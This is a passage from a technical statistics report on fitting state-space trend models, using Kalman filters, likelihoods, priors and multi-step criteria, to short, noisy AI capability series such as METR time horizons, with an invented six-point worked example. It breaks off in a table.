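A very large number $\kappa$ is a poor substitute for an infinite initial variance. After the first observation, the exact variance of the level is $\kappa - \kappa^2/(\kappa+\sigma_\varepsilon^2)$, which is almost exactly $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. But if the noise variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is 1 and $\kappa$ is $10^{16}$, double-precision arithmetic rounds $\kappa + 1$ to $\kappa$. The subtraction then gives zero, and the filter continues as if the level were known exactly. Snyder and Saligari (1992),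 in *Kalman Filtering*, describe this failure of the ordinary filter when it starts from infinite variances.

*The Diffuse Kalman Filter* (De Jong, 1991) avoids the problem by slightly extending the recursions to take the limit algebraically, and Stata uses this filter. The R package documented in *KFAS* (2016) uses another exact method, which splits the starting variance into an infinite part and a finite part. It updates the two parts separately until the infinite part is zero, then switches to the usual equations.

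A forecaster could instead treat the starting level and slope as fixed unknowns and choose the values that fit best. This gives the *profile likelihood*, which is biased because it treats the fitted starting values as if they were known. Dividing a sum of squares by $n$ instead of $n-1$ causes a similar bias by ignoring that the mean was estimated from the same data. The bias matters in short series. In the six-point series (0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7), the sum of squares for the random walk with drift is 1.2. The profile method divides this by the five steps to get a variance of 0.24, while the diffuse method divides it by four to get 0.30.

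Francke, Koopman and de Vos (2008), in *Likelihood Functions for State Space Models with Diffuse Initial Conditions*, report a more serious consequence. In simulations of a local level model whose level did move, the profile likelihood often estimated the level variance as exactly zero, while the diffuse likelihood did so much less often. Proietti and Luati give an example with 100 simulated observations, ten of them deleted, and a level variance one hundredth of the noise variance. The diffuse estimate of that ratio was closer to the truth than the profile estimate. This is only one simulated series, but it agrees with the larger experiments.

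Francke and colleagues also found a case where the diffuse likelihood is unsafe. Starting values affect later observations through weights. In a straight line, for example, the initial slope counts once in the second observation, twice in the third, and so on. If these weights depend on a parameter being estimated, the diffuse likelihoods for different values of that parameter are not comparable. Their example is several series that share a common trend. For a single series, this problem does not arise for any undamped trend model, because the weights are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, whatever the variances. It does arise for a damped trend with a diffuse initial slope, because the slope enters later observations with weights $\phi$, $\phi + \phi^2$ and so on. A forecaster who uses the diffuse likelihood to choose between $\phi = 0.8$ and $\phi = 1$ is therefore comparing numbers on slightly different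 scales. Francke and colleagues recommend the *marginal likelihood*, which corrects for this by adding a term for the size of the weights.

### The likelihood of the six points

The random walk with drift and the smooth trend without noise both start with an unknown level and slope. The first observation sets the level, and the second sets the slope at one doubling per half-year. Each of the four remaining observations produces a one-step-ahead prediction error.

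For the random walk with drift, the estimated drift is the average of the $k$ changes so far, and its variance is $\sigma^2/k$. The next observation adds a random step with variance $\sigma^2$, so the multiplier is $f = 1 + 1/k$. The Kalman gain for the drift is $1/(k+1)$, the same weight used to update a running average. For the smooth trend, the forecast repeats the last change and the error is a single slope disturbance, so the multiplier is always 1.

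| Half-year | Observed | Random walk: forecast | Error | Multiplier | Drift afterwards | Smooth trend: forecast | Error | Multiplier | Slope afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3/2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4/3 | 1.25 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 7 | 6.25 | 0.75 | 5/4 | 1.4 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

For the random walk, the scaled squared errors are 1 ÷ 4/3 = 0.75 and 0.5625 ÷ 5/4 = 0.45. They add up to 1.2, so $\hat\sigma^2 = 0.30$. The multipliers have a product of 5. The maximised log-likelihood is

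$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[4\ln 2\pi + 4 + 4\ln 0.30 + \ln 5\right] = -4.07$$

For the smooth trend, the only non-zero error is 1, so $\hat\sigma^2 = 0.25$, and the multipliers contribute nothing:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[4\ln 2\pi + 4 + 4\ln 0.25\right] = -2.90$$

The difference of 1.17 makes the data $e^{1.17}$, or 3.2, times as probable under the smooth trend as under the random walk. The comparison is fair because each model has one estimated variance and uses up the same two observations.

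The smaller estimated variance, which reflects the size of the errors, accounts for only 0.365 of this lead. The multipliers account for the other 0.805. The random walk allowed for a wide range of outcomes early on, when its drift was estimated from one or two changes, and then the series did exactly what both models forecast. The smooth trend had a narrower range, so it gave those outcomes a higher probability.

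The calculation for the straight line plus noise is the same, with each forecast coming from a regression on the earlier points. The errors are 0, 0, 1 and 1.2, and the multipliers are 6, 10/3, 5/2 and 21/10. The first multipliers are the largest because a line fitted to two or three noisy points predicts the next one poorly. The log-likelihood is −5.39. Smooth trends with some noise lie between this model and the noiseless version.

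| Model | Maximised log-likelihood | Forecast 8 periods ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth trend without noise | −2.90 | 23.0 |
| Smooth trend, slope variance ÷ noise variance = 1 | −4.07 | 21.5 |
| The same, ratio 0.1 | −5.13 | 18.5 |
| The same, ratio 0.01 | −5.36 | 17.5 |
| Straight line plus noise | −5.39 | 17.4 |
| Random walk with drift | −4.07 | 18.2 |

No other setting of the three variances in the local linear trend model gives these points a higher likelihood than the smooth trend without noise. Maximum likelihood therefore sets the noise and level variances to exactly zero, which gives the highest forecast in the table, 23 doublings. The random walk's forecast is 4.8 doublings lower, a factor of 28.

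Most of the evidence for this choice comes from the last observation. After five points, the random walk's errors are 0, 0 and 1 with multipliers 2, 3/2 and 4/3, and the smooth trend's are 0, 0 and 1 with a multiplier of 1 each time. The smooth trend leads by only 0.26 in log-likelihood, a likelihood ratio of 1.3, which is very weak evidence. Both models missed the fifth observation by one doubling, and at that point the miss could have reflected either a single jump or a change of pace. The sixth observation adds the remaining 0.91, more than three quarters of the final lead.

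The ranking is sensitive to the last observation. If that observation had been 6 instead of 7, the smooth trend's last error would have been −1 and the random walk's −0.25, and the random walk would have led by 1.03. The two models tie when the last value is about 6.5, so a final reading 28% lower on the original scale would have reversed the ranking. METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 extended further, to 47% below its central estimate.

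A common rule for long series keeps every parameter value whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. Here it would keep the noisy smooth trend with a ratio of 1 and reject the one with a ratio of 0.1. The rule is unreliable here because there are only four errors and because the fitted noise and level variances are both zero. Proietti and Luati point out that such tests lose their usual distribution when the hypothesis puts a variance at zero, the edge of its possible range.

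### Finding the maximum

Most models have no formula for the best variance ratios, so a program searches for them. It runs the filter through the whole series for one set of values, computes the log-likelihood, moves to a better set and repeats until the improvement is negligible. Proietti and Luati describe a quasi-Newton search, which uses the gradient and curvature of the log-likelihood to choose the direction and length of each move. They also describe the *EM algorithm*, which alternates between estimating the unobserved level and slope from the current variances and re-estimating the variances from those estimates. When Stata fits the local level model to its 2,303 weeks of unemployment claims, the log-likelihood rises from −9,954.8 to −9,893.2 in seven steps.

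A variance cannot be negative, but an unconstrained search may try negative values. The usual remedy is to search over the logarithm of each variance, as van den Brakel and Roels (2010) did in *Intervention analysis with state-space models to estimate discontinuities*, a study of how redesigning a survey shifted its results. However, if the best value is exactly zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and the search keeps moving toward it along an almost flat likelihood. In the six-point series, setting the noise variance to a hundredth of the slope variance lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.004 compared with no noise.

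Stata's manual says this is the most common reason a search fails to converge. It advises users to limit the number of steps, see which variance is approaching zero and drop that component. It describes this as a way to get interpretable estimates, not a method for selecting models. Following the advice on the six points would mean dropping the noise, which gives the forecast of 23.

Once the search has converged, the forecaster extrapolates. MathWorks' MATLAB example *Model Local Trends in Global Carbon Emissions* is typical. It fits a smooth trend with noise to 121 annual totals by maximum likelihood and estimates a slope variance about a quarter of the noise variance. It then forecasts ten years ahead by assuming that the current growth will continue. Ecologists do something similar with much shorter series. *Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk* (2025) fits a noisy random walk with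 drift to population counts, using the exact diffuse likelihood, to estimate the probability of extinction well beyond the period the data cover. Neither fit depends on how far ahead the forecast will look.

### Why one-step errors are enough under a correct model

One-step errors are enough even for long-range forecasts, because the product of the one-step densities is exactly the joint density of the entire series. That includes the dependence between distant observations. If a random change in the slope raises both the fifth and sixth observations, the likelihood includes this dependence because the forecast of the sixth depends on the fifth.

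Given the model's weights, long-range forecast errors contain no information that is missing from the one-step errors, because an error several steps ahead is a weighted sum of one-step errors. The weights depend on the model. For the smooth trend without noise, they are 1 for the latest error, 2 for the one before and 3 for the one before that. From the fourth observation, this model forecast 5 for the sixth, and the actual value was 7. The one-step errors were 1 for the fifth observation and 0 for the sixth, so the two-step error is 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. From the third observation the forecast was also 5. The one-step error for the fourth observation was 0, so the three-step error is 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 2. Proietti and Luati make the more general point that the filter is a reversible linear transformation of the data, so anyone with the one-step errors, the parameters and the starting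 values can rebuild the series exactly.

If the model is right, maximum likelihood uses all the information in the series about the parameters, and a criterion based on long-range errors can only use that information less well. For example, one can estimate the step variance of a random walk without drift by averaging the squared one-period changes, or by averaging the squared eight-period changes over every overlapping stretch of the series and dividing by eight. Both estimates approach the true variance in a long series, but the sampling variance of the second is about 5.4 times as large, so it needs more than five times as much data for the same precision.

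An estimator is *efficient* if, as the series grows, no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller sampling variance. Maximum likelihood has this property under standard conditions. The proof came late for models with trends because the usual theory assumes series that fluctuate around a fixed average. When Chang, Miller and Park wrote *Extracting a Common Stochastic Trend* (2008), they knew of no earlier formal theory for the Kalman filter with trending data. They analysed several series that share one random-walk trend and proved that the maximum likelihood estimates converge to the true values. The errors of some estimates shrink in proportion to $1/n$ instead of the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$. Ordinary standard errors and tests remain valid in large samples. They expect the result to extend to more general models, though their own model has no changing slope.

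Besides a long series, these guarantees require that the model be correctly specified and that the true parameter values lie inside the permitted range, not on its edge. Correct specification matters most for long-range forecasts. A constant growth rate means a slope variance of zero, which is on the edge, so the usual theory is least reliable for deciding whether the growth rate of an AI series has changed at all.

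## What short, noisy and irregular AI series do to the fit

With fifteen to forty data points, a forecaster can seldom tell a constant growth rate from one that drifts enough to matter four years ahead. In such cases, maximum likelihood often estimates the slope variance as exactly zero. Peculiarities of AI data also push that estimate up or down for reasons unrelated to growth.

### Estimates that land on zero

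If measurement noise is negligible, the change from one period to the next in the local linear trend model is the growth rate plus a level step:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = b_{t-1} + \eta_t, \qquad b_t = b_{t-1} + \zeta_t$$

This is the local level model with the growth rate in place of the level and the level steps in place of the noise, so results about the level variance in that model apply directly to the slope variance.

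The choice between the profile and the diffuse likelihood matters even when the true variance is zero, as Shephard and Harvey (1990) found in *On the Probability of Estimating a Deterministic Component*. Shephard (1993), in *Distribution of the ML Estimator of an MA(1)*, worked out the distribution for a diffuse start. In a long series, the estimate is exactly zero when

$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} \frac{u_j^2}{j^2\pi^2} \le \frac{1}{6}$$

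where the $u_j$ are independent standard normal draws. The right-hand side is the average value of the left. Each term measures a wave in the data, starting with the slowest, and that one carries 61% of the total weight. It is roughly the contrast between growth early in the series and growth late in it. Squared normal draws are mostly small, with a few large values that pull up their average, so the sum falls below its average 65.7% of the time. The likelihood would then be highest at a zero or negative variance, as Estima's *Stock Watson JASA 1998* notes, and the search stops at zero.

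Zero is the right estimate there, but it is also common when the growth rate does drift, which statisticians call the *pile-up problem*. Stock and Watson (1998), in *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model*, measured it by simulation. They expressed the amount of drift as $\lambda = T\sigma_\zeta/\sigma_\eta$, the number of observations times the size of a typical slope change relative to a typical level step. Their simulated series had 500 observations, so the figures are only approximate for a series of 20.

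| $\lambda$ | $\sigma_\zeta/\sigma_\eta$ with 20 changes | Estimate is zero: profile likelihood | Estimate is zero: diffuse likelihood | Estimate is zero: median-unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 96% | 66% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 72% | 40% | 29% |
| 7 | 0.35 | 48% | 24% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 30% | 13% | 9% |
| 14 | 0.7 | 15% | 6% | 4% |

Formal tests of constant growth do no better. They detect the drift about a quarter of the time when $\lambda$ is 4 and half the time when it is 7.

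For an AI series with 20 quarterly changes and a typical level step of a quarter of a doubling, $\lambda = 7$ means that the growth rate typically changes by about 0.09 doublings per quarter each quarter, and by about 0.35 over four years. If the series now doubles every six months, doubling times within one standard deviation after four years range from 3.5 to 20 months. A test would miss drift of this size half the time, and the diffuse likelihood estimate of the drift would be zero in about one series out of four. A forecaster who accepts the zero gets a forecast standard deviation of 1 doubling at sixteen quarters, but the true value is 3.2 even when the current level and slope are known exactly.

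The fit can also fail in the opposite direction when a series is very short. Shephard found that with only a few observations, the estimated variance ratio has a considerable chance of being infinite. This happened with the six-point series, whose best fit had a positive slope variance and zero for every other variance.

Stock and Watson's remedy estimates $\lambda$ from a statistic that measures how unstable growth looks, such as the largest F statistic over all possible break dates. Simulations give the median of this statistic for every $\lambda$, and the estimate is the $\lambda$ whose median matches the observed value. A statistic of 5.0, for example, gives $\lambda \approx 4.2$. The estimate is too high as often as it is too low. It is about as precise as the diffuse likelihood when drift is small, but clearly less precise once $\lambda$ passes 10. TomDoan reports considerable simulation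 error in the published lookup table and provides a recomputed one in *Stock and Watson JASA 1998 (Median Unbiased Estimator)*, a post on the forum of the statistics program RATS.

Stock and Watson applied the methods to growth in US output per head from 1947 to 1995, using 195 quarterly observations, five to ten times as many as an AI series has. The profile likelihood gave a slope variance of zero, and so constant trend growth of 1.80% a year. With the diffuse likelihood, trend growth fell from 1.91% in the 1950s to 1.68% in the early 1990s. The largest of the median-unbiased estimates gave a fall from 2.25% to 1.36%. None of their tests rejected constant growth at the 10% level.

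### A prior on the slope variance

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a distribution over the parameter values that seem plausible before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood to get a *posterior*. The forecaster then averages the forecasts from all the values, weighted by the posterior, instead of choosing a single value.

In a rough version worked by hand, equal prior weights on the five smooth-trend fits to the six-point series give an average forecast of 21.8 doublings. A forecaster who thinks growth rates seldom change might use prior weights of 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 35%, in order from no noise to the straight line, and would get 20.2. Maximum likelihood alone gave 23, about seven times the 20.2 forecast on the original scale. The average is less fragile than the maximum because no single value determines it, but with only six points, the prior still has a good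 deal of influence.

The customary prior for a variance is the inverse gamma distribution, chosen mostly because it makes the computation easy. It gives almost no weight to values very near zero, so it nearly rules out constant growth in advance. Frühwirth-Schnatter and Wagner (2009), in *Stochastic model specification search for Gaussian and partial non-Gaussian state space models*, proposed a different one. They rewrote the local linear trend model as

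$$y_t = \mu_0 + a_0 t + \sigma_\eta \tilde\mu_t + \sigma_\zeta \tilde A_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\tilde\mu_t$ is a random walk with steps of variance 1, and $\tilde A_t$ is the running total of another. In this form, $\sigma_\zeta$ behaves like a regression coefficient. Its sign makes no difference, because a random walk is as likely as its mirror image, so the model can allow negative values. Zero then lies in the middle of the range and no longer at its edge, and a normal prior centred on zero is a natural choice. If the posterior has two humps, one on each side of zero, the growth rate has drifted. A single hump at zero points to constant growth.

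Frühwirth-Schnatter and Wagner also added three on–off switches, for the initial slope, the level steps and the slope changes. The eight combinations include the straight line and the local level model, and each has a prior probability of one eighth. The forecaster can then average over models as well as parameter values.

The choice of prior matters most in the situation AI forecasters are in, where a variance may be close to zero. *Sparse Bayesian State-Space and Time-Varying Parameter Models* (2022) reports that replacing the inverse gamma prior hardly changes the results when a variance is clearly positive, but considerably affects the uncertainty when it is close to zero. *Achieving Shrinkage in a Time-Varying Parameter Model Framework* (2016) develops a stronger form of shrinkage, with a sharp spike at zero. Even a flat prior can lead to a different conclusion from maximum likelihood.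 Kim and Kim (2013), in *The 'Pile-up Problem' in Trend-Cycle Decomposition of Real GDP*, re-estimated a published model of US output. Maximum likelihood had implied that output may fluctuate around a fixed trend, but with the same model and a flat prior, most of the variation came from a trend that moves at random.

Averaging over the slope variance does not help if a wandering slope is the wrong description of growth. For example, *Forecasting*, a chapter on a Bayesian package for these models, uses a local linear trend to extend daily values of the S&P 500 share index by 360 days. The resulting intervals are implausibly wide, with some probability of an index near zero. Letting the slope return to a long-run average gives much more believable intervals.

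### Measurement error that models share

METR publishes confidence intervals with its time horizons, and a state-space model can accept a separate noise variance for every observation, so the intervals could supply those variances. In a note of January 2026, METR put the usual error at about a factor of 2 in each direction. On a base-2 log scale this is one doubling either way, or a standard deviation of about half a doubling. The error is larger for the newest models. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. This is a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings, and the interval extends further above the estimate than below it.

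However, these errors are not independent, because every model takes the same tasks. METR gets its intervals by resampling task families, tasks and attempts, and in its March 2026 analysis it identified the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. If the tasks of around two hours happen to be easy, the estimates for all models near that level will be too high. METR notes that comparisons between two models are therefore somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest.

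An error that is the same for all models on the log scale shifts the whole series up or down without changing its growth rate, but an error that depends on a model's capability can distort the growth rate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, letting a task's difficulty for AI depend flexibly on how long it takes humans. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes and o1's was 39, so the frontier crossed this flat stretch between early 2023 and late 2024. Steady progress would look like a burst of growth in that period and a slowdown afterwards. The one-step errors would be positive several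 times in a row and then negative, and a trend model would attribute that to a changing slope. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential trend, and their fit does not use release dates.

A forecaster who enters METR's full intervals as independent noise will overstate the noise and mistake real changes in growth for it. If the program estimates the noise instead, it will capture only the part that differs between neighbouring models and attribute the shared part to the level or the slope. It would be better to use the same resampled tasks for every model, recompute every time horizon, refit the trend and see how much the slope variance changes. METR's published intervals cannot be used for this because METR resamples separately for each model.

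The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of 4. Most of the longer tasks have only expert guesses. METR's January note includes a warning from Tom Cunningham, a colleague of its author, that systematic errors in these guesses could distort the apparent acceleration of growth in 2025.

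### The edge of the task set

METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours and few that take more than an hour or two. *How to game the METR plot* counted 14 tasks of one to four hours in the original suite, the range that frontier models' time horizons passed through in 2025. Near the suite's upper limit, the time-horizon estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted success curve, because few tasks are hard enough to show where a model begins to fail.

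METR's March 2026 analysis shows how far the result for Claude Opus 4.6 can move:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Remove a penalty term that METR had included by mistake | up to −20% for recent models |
| Use other reasonable success curves | up to −35% |
| Leave out the publicly available tasks | −40%, from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min |
| Correct for noise in the human times | roughly −25% to −40% |
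| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | from about 12 hours to 9 |

In the last row, a strictly better record lowers the estimate. This happens because a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Almost all of these changes lower the estimate for the newest models and have less effect on earlier ones. METR judges that estimates under reasonable choices generally stay within its confidence intervals.

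The errors from saturation are thus mostly in one direction and grow towards the end of the series, where they do the most harm because a model with a drifting slope relies most on the latest points. Leaving out the public tasks lowers the value for Opus 4.6 by more than the 28% that would have reversed the ranking of models in the six-point series.

Joining estimates from an old and a new task suite can also distort the trend. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the gap between one GPT-4 version and GPT-5 grew by 1.85 doublings. A series with GPT-4 from the old suite and GPT-5 from the new one would show part of that increase as growth. It is safest to use only systems measured on the same suite. If that is impossible, the forecaster can add a one-time shift at the known date of the change, as van den Brakel and Roels did for redesigned surveys, and estimate its size from systems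 measured on both suites. For shifts at unknown dates, Trimbur's *Statistical modeling of stochastic level shifts in time series* gives the trend's random steps a heavy-tailed distribution, so that most steps are small and an occasional large one does not inflate the variance for every other period.

Estimates of training compute have larger errors, and the size of the error varies more from model to model. On a log scale, Epoch's three confidence bands correspond to standard deviations of about 1, 2 and 3 doublings, while frontier compute grows by 2.3 doublings a year. A single noise variance for all points would give GPT-4's speculative figure the same weight as a well-documented one. Separate variances give speculative points little weight, but they shorten the effective series, which makes a slope estimate of zero more likely. Past estimates also get revised, so one-step errors in today's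 data differ from those a forecaster would have made at the time. A fair rolling-origin test needs the estimates as they stood on each date.

### Series made of records

Frontier series often keep only the models that beat everything before them, and *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR mostly measures models it expects to push the frontier. This kind of selection can create apparent growth. *Modelling record times in sport with extreme value methods* (Adam and Tawn, 2016) points out that records show a trend even when the underlying process has none, because the best of many attempts tends to beat the best of a few.

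If several models are equally capable and each measurement has an error of half a doubling, the best of two readings is on average 0.28 doublings too high, and the best of nine is 0.74 too high. If two models a year compete for the record at first and nine a year do so two years later, picking the highest reading adds up to 0.46 doublings to the apparent growth. With a doubling every six months, real growth over those two years is four doublings, so the estimated growth rate is at most about a tenth too high. If the number of contenders stays constant, the records are too high by a constant amount and the estimated growth rate is unaffected.

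Using a series of records affects the one-step errors in a way that is harder to correct. The series cannot fall, so a lucky reading stays in place until a better model beats it. Noise that should affect only one observation then looks like a lasting step in the level, and the fit will tend to set the noise variance too low and the level variance too high.

A series of records leaves out the information in the AI models that set no record. If $F(r)$ is the probability that an AI model scores below the standing record $r$, each failed attempt contributes a factor $F(r)$ to the likelihood. *Parametric likelihood inference for record breaking problems* treats the failures as missing data in this way, allows the underlying average to shift over time, and applies the method to the Olympic high jump. AI series usually allow a simpler solution, which is to fit the trend model to every measured AI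 model, including those that set no record.

### Uneven gaps between releases

The equations so far assume one observation per period. *Forecasting* notes that the slope should be multiplied by the elapsed time, and that textbooks leave out this factor because it is always 1. Holt's method makes the same assumption, and *Forecasting non-seasonal time series with missing observations* (1989) shows how to modify it for gaps.

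AI models are released at irregular intervals. METR's March 2026 analysis covers 20 models: two from 2023, seven from 2024, nine from 2025 and two from early 2026. Three of them came out within one week in November 2025. Treating each release as one period would make growth appear to slow as releases become more frequent. With a doubling every six months, each release brings half a doubling if there are four a year, but only a sixth of one if there are twelve.

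The solution is to let the level and slope move continuously. Suppose the gap between two releases is $\delta$. The slope's random changes accumulate in proportion to time, so their variance is $\delta\sigma_\zeta^2$. A slope change that happens a time $s$ before the next release raises the level there by $s$ times its size. Adding up the squares of these contributions over the gap gives $\int_0^\delta s^2\,ds = \delta^3/3$. The full set is

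$$\text{Var(slope change)} = \delta\,\sigma_\zeta^2, \qquad \text{Var(level step)} = \delta\,\sigma_\eta^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\delta^3\sigma_\zeta^2$$

with a covariance of $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2\sigma_\zeta^2$ between the two. The noise variance does not depend on the gap, because each release gets one measurement however long the wait. The Kalman filter runs as before and uses the actual gap at each step. With $\delta = 1$ the result differs slightly from the usual model, since the slope can now change within a period.

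The cube has a large effect. The table gives the variance added between one observation and the next, in squared doublings. It uses the earlier quarterly example, with level steps of 0.25 doublings and slope changes of 0.0875, and includes METR's typical measurement error of half a doubling.

| Time to the next observation | Noise | Level steps | Slope changes | Share from slope changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
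| Two weeks | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.004% |
| One quarter | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.8% |
| One year | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 25% |
| Four years | 0.25 | 1.00 | 10.5 | 89% |

When releases are two weeks apart, the slope variance has almost no direct effect on a one-step error, though it accounts for most of the uncertainty four years out. The likelihood can still provide an estimate of it, because small slope changes add up over many releases and the filter carries them forward. But that estimate depends on the model correctly describing how the changes add up.

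Frequent releases add information if the trend model is right, but if it is wrong, the estimate depends on how often developers release AI models. Suppose that growth comes in bursts, with deviations from the long-run rate that have a typical size of $s$ and fade by half every six months. A forecaster who assumes a random-walk slope and observes the growth rate directly would estimate the slope variance from changes in that rate. For the same growth history, monthly releases would give about 2.6$s^2$ a year, and releases every two years about 0.9$s^2$. Projected over four years, the first estimate implies that the growth rate will typically wander 3.2$s$ from its present value, and the second 1.9$s$. In reality it stays within about $s$ of its long-run rate.

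## Fitting by multi-step errors

A long-range forecaster can choose a model's variances to minimize the errors they would have produced at the same horizon. David Cox proposed this for exponential smoothing in 1961, and statisticians have since devised several versions that differ in which errors they count and how they combine them. In a short series, the choice of version can matter as much as the choice of trend model.

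### Collecting the errors

The forecaster picks trial values for the variances and runs the Kalman filter through the series as before. After observation $t$ the filter has a level $\ell_t$ and a slope $\hat b_t$, which give a forecast for $h$ periods later. The error is

$$e_{t+h|t} = y_{t+h} - (\ell_t + h\,\hat b_t)$$

The forecaster runs the filter, forecasts $h$ periods ahead from every date that has an observation $h$ periods later, and combines the errors into one number. The forecaster then changes the variances and repeats these steps until the number stops falling. When AI models come out at uneven intervals, $h$ is measured in elapsed time, and the forecaster pairs each release with later ones about $h$ after it.

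The first two observations set the starting values, so a series of $n$ points gives $n-h-1$ errors at distance $h$. Twenty quarterly points give 18 errors at one quarter, 11 at two years and 3 at four years. The three four-year forecasts start from the second, third and fourth points, when the filter has the least data to work from, and the periods they cover share 14 quarters.

This search finds the ratios between the variances but not their overall scale, which the forecaster needs for intervals. The fitted model implies that the error variance at distance $h$ is a multiple of the one-step variance. McElroy and Wildi (2013), in *Multi-step-ahead estimation of time series models*, get the scale by dividing the smallest mean squared error at distance $h$ by that multiple.

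### What each criterion rewards

The simplest multi-step criterion is the mean squared error at one distance:

$$\text{MSE}_h = \frac{1}{N_h}\sum_t e_{t+h|t}^2$$

where $N_h$ is the number of errors. It rewards accuracy at distance $h$ and ignores everything nearer. The *trace* criterion adds up the mean squared errors at all distances from 1 to $h$:

$$\text{Trace}_h = \sum_{j=1}^{h} \text{MSE}_j$$

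Distant errors are usually much larger than near ones, so they dominate the sum. The *geometric* version adds logarithms instead:

$$\text{Geo}_h = \sum_{j=1}^{h} \ln \text{MSE}_j$$

Under the geometric criterion, halving the error at one quarter counts as much as halving it at four years. Suppose model A has mean squared errors of 0.25, 2, 6 and 16 at distances 1 to 4, and model B has 1, 3, 6 and 12. B has the lower trace, 22 against 24.25, because its error at distance 4 is smaller. But A is better on the geometric criterion, because the product of its errors is 48, compared with 216 for B.

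The *cumulative* criterion adds up the errors along each forecast path before squaring:

$$\text{Cum}_h = \frac{1}{N_h}\sum_t \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{h} e_{t+j|t}\Big)^2$$

Fitting by the cumulative error over the forecast horizon suits a forecaster who needs a total, such as a shop's sales until the next delivery. Errors of opposite sign cancel, and a forecast that is too low at every step scores badly.

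The *joint path* criterion collects the errors from each starting date into a vector $E_t = (e_{t+1|t}, \dots, e_{t+h|t})'$, estimates the covariance matrix of those vectors, and takes the logarithm of its determinant:

$$\text{Joint}_h = \ln\det\Big(\frac{1}{N_h}\sum_t E_t E_t'\Big)$$

If the errors are normal, minimising this criterion maximises the likelihood of whole paths of $h$ observations. It is the only one of the five that accounts for the correlation between errors at different horizons, such as one and two quarters ahead.

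Multi-step fitting methods that share a name in software can weight errors differently. Kourentzes and Trapero (2018), in *On the use of multi-step cost functions for generating forecasts*, average the errors at each forecast distance before combining the distances. With 20 quarterly points and distances up to 16 quarters, each of the three errors at the longest distance then has six times the weight of a one-step error. Svetunkov, in *Decreasing uncertainty in decision making using trace forecast likelihood*, divides all the squared errors by the same number, so they have equal weight.

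### The six points again

The invented series 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 has two three-step errors. The random walk with drift and the smooth trend without noise both have a slope of 1 after the second and third points. From the second point, both forecast 4 for the fifth point and miss by 1. From the third point, both forecast 5 for the sixth point and miss by 2. Both models have a mean squared error of 2.5, so they tie on the three-step criterion.

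Many other models tie with these two. The first four points lie exactly on a line, and any undamped local linear trend model extends such a line unchanged, whatever its variances. All of these models therefore have two-step errors of 0, 1 and 2, three-step errors of 1 and 2, and a single four-step error of 2. Models that forecast anything from 17.4 to 23 doublings for period 14 tie exactly at each of these distances. There are no errors at five or more steps, so there is none at eight steps, the distance of the forecast.

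| Model | Mean squared one-step error | Trace, distances 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth trend without noise | 0.25 | 8.42 |
| Random walk with drift | 0.39 | 8.56 |
| Straight line plus noise | 0.61 | 8.78 |

The trace ranks the models only because it includes the one-step errors. Minimizing it selects the smooth trend without noise, as the likelihood did, so the forecast is again 23.

More data would help, but slowly. The growth rate changed at the fifth point, and an eight-step criterion cannot reflect that change until it includes the error of a forecast made from the fifth point. That requires thirteen observations, so the forecaster would have to wait another three and a half years.

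The three-step errors do widen the intervals. For the random walk, McElroy and Wildi's rule divides 2.5 by 3 to give a one-step variance of 0.83, compared with 0.30 from the likelihood. If the drift is taken as known, the standard deviation eight periods ahead rises from 1.55 to 2.6 doublings.

### Refitting, regressing and iterating

*Iterating* is the standard procedure. The forecaster fits the model once, by its one-step errors, and runs it forward as many periods as necessary.

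*Refitting* keeps the model but chooses new parameter values for each forecast distance by minimising $\text{MSE}_h$. Forecasts for one and four years ahead then use the same equations with different smoothing weights.

In *direct regression*, the forecaster regresses the value $h$ periods ahead on what was known at the time, such as the latest level and the latest change, and applies the estimated coefficients to today's data. The method does not use the model's equations. Twenty quarterly points give only three observations for this regression at a four-year horizon. A regression with a constant, a level and a change has three coefficients, so it would normally fit those observations perfectly and leave no residuals for estimating the forecast error.

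Chevillon (2005), in the survey *Direct multi-step estimation and forecasting*, notes that writers have used the name "direct multi-step" for both refitting and regression. To see the difference, suppose that departures of growth from its long-run rate have a correlation of 0.5 one quarter apart and 0.3 four quarters apart, and that the forecaster's model assumes they fade by a constant factor $\phi$ each quarter.

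| Procedure | Estimate | Share of today's departure left after four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Iterating | $\phi = 0.5$ | $0.5^4 = 0.06$ |
| Refitting at distance 4 | $\phi = 0.74$ | $0.74^4 = 0.30$ |
| Direct regression | coefficient 0.30 | 0.30 |

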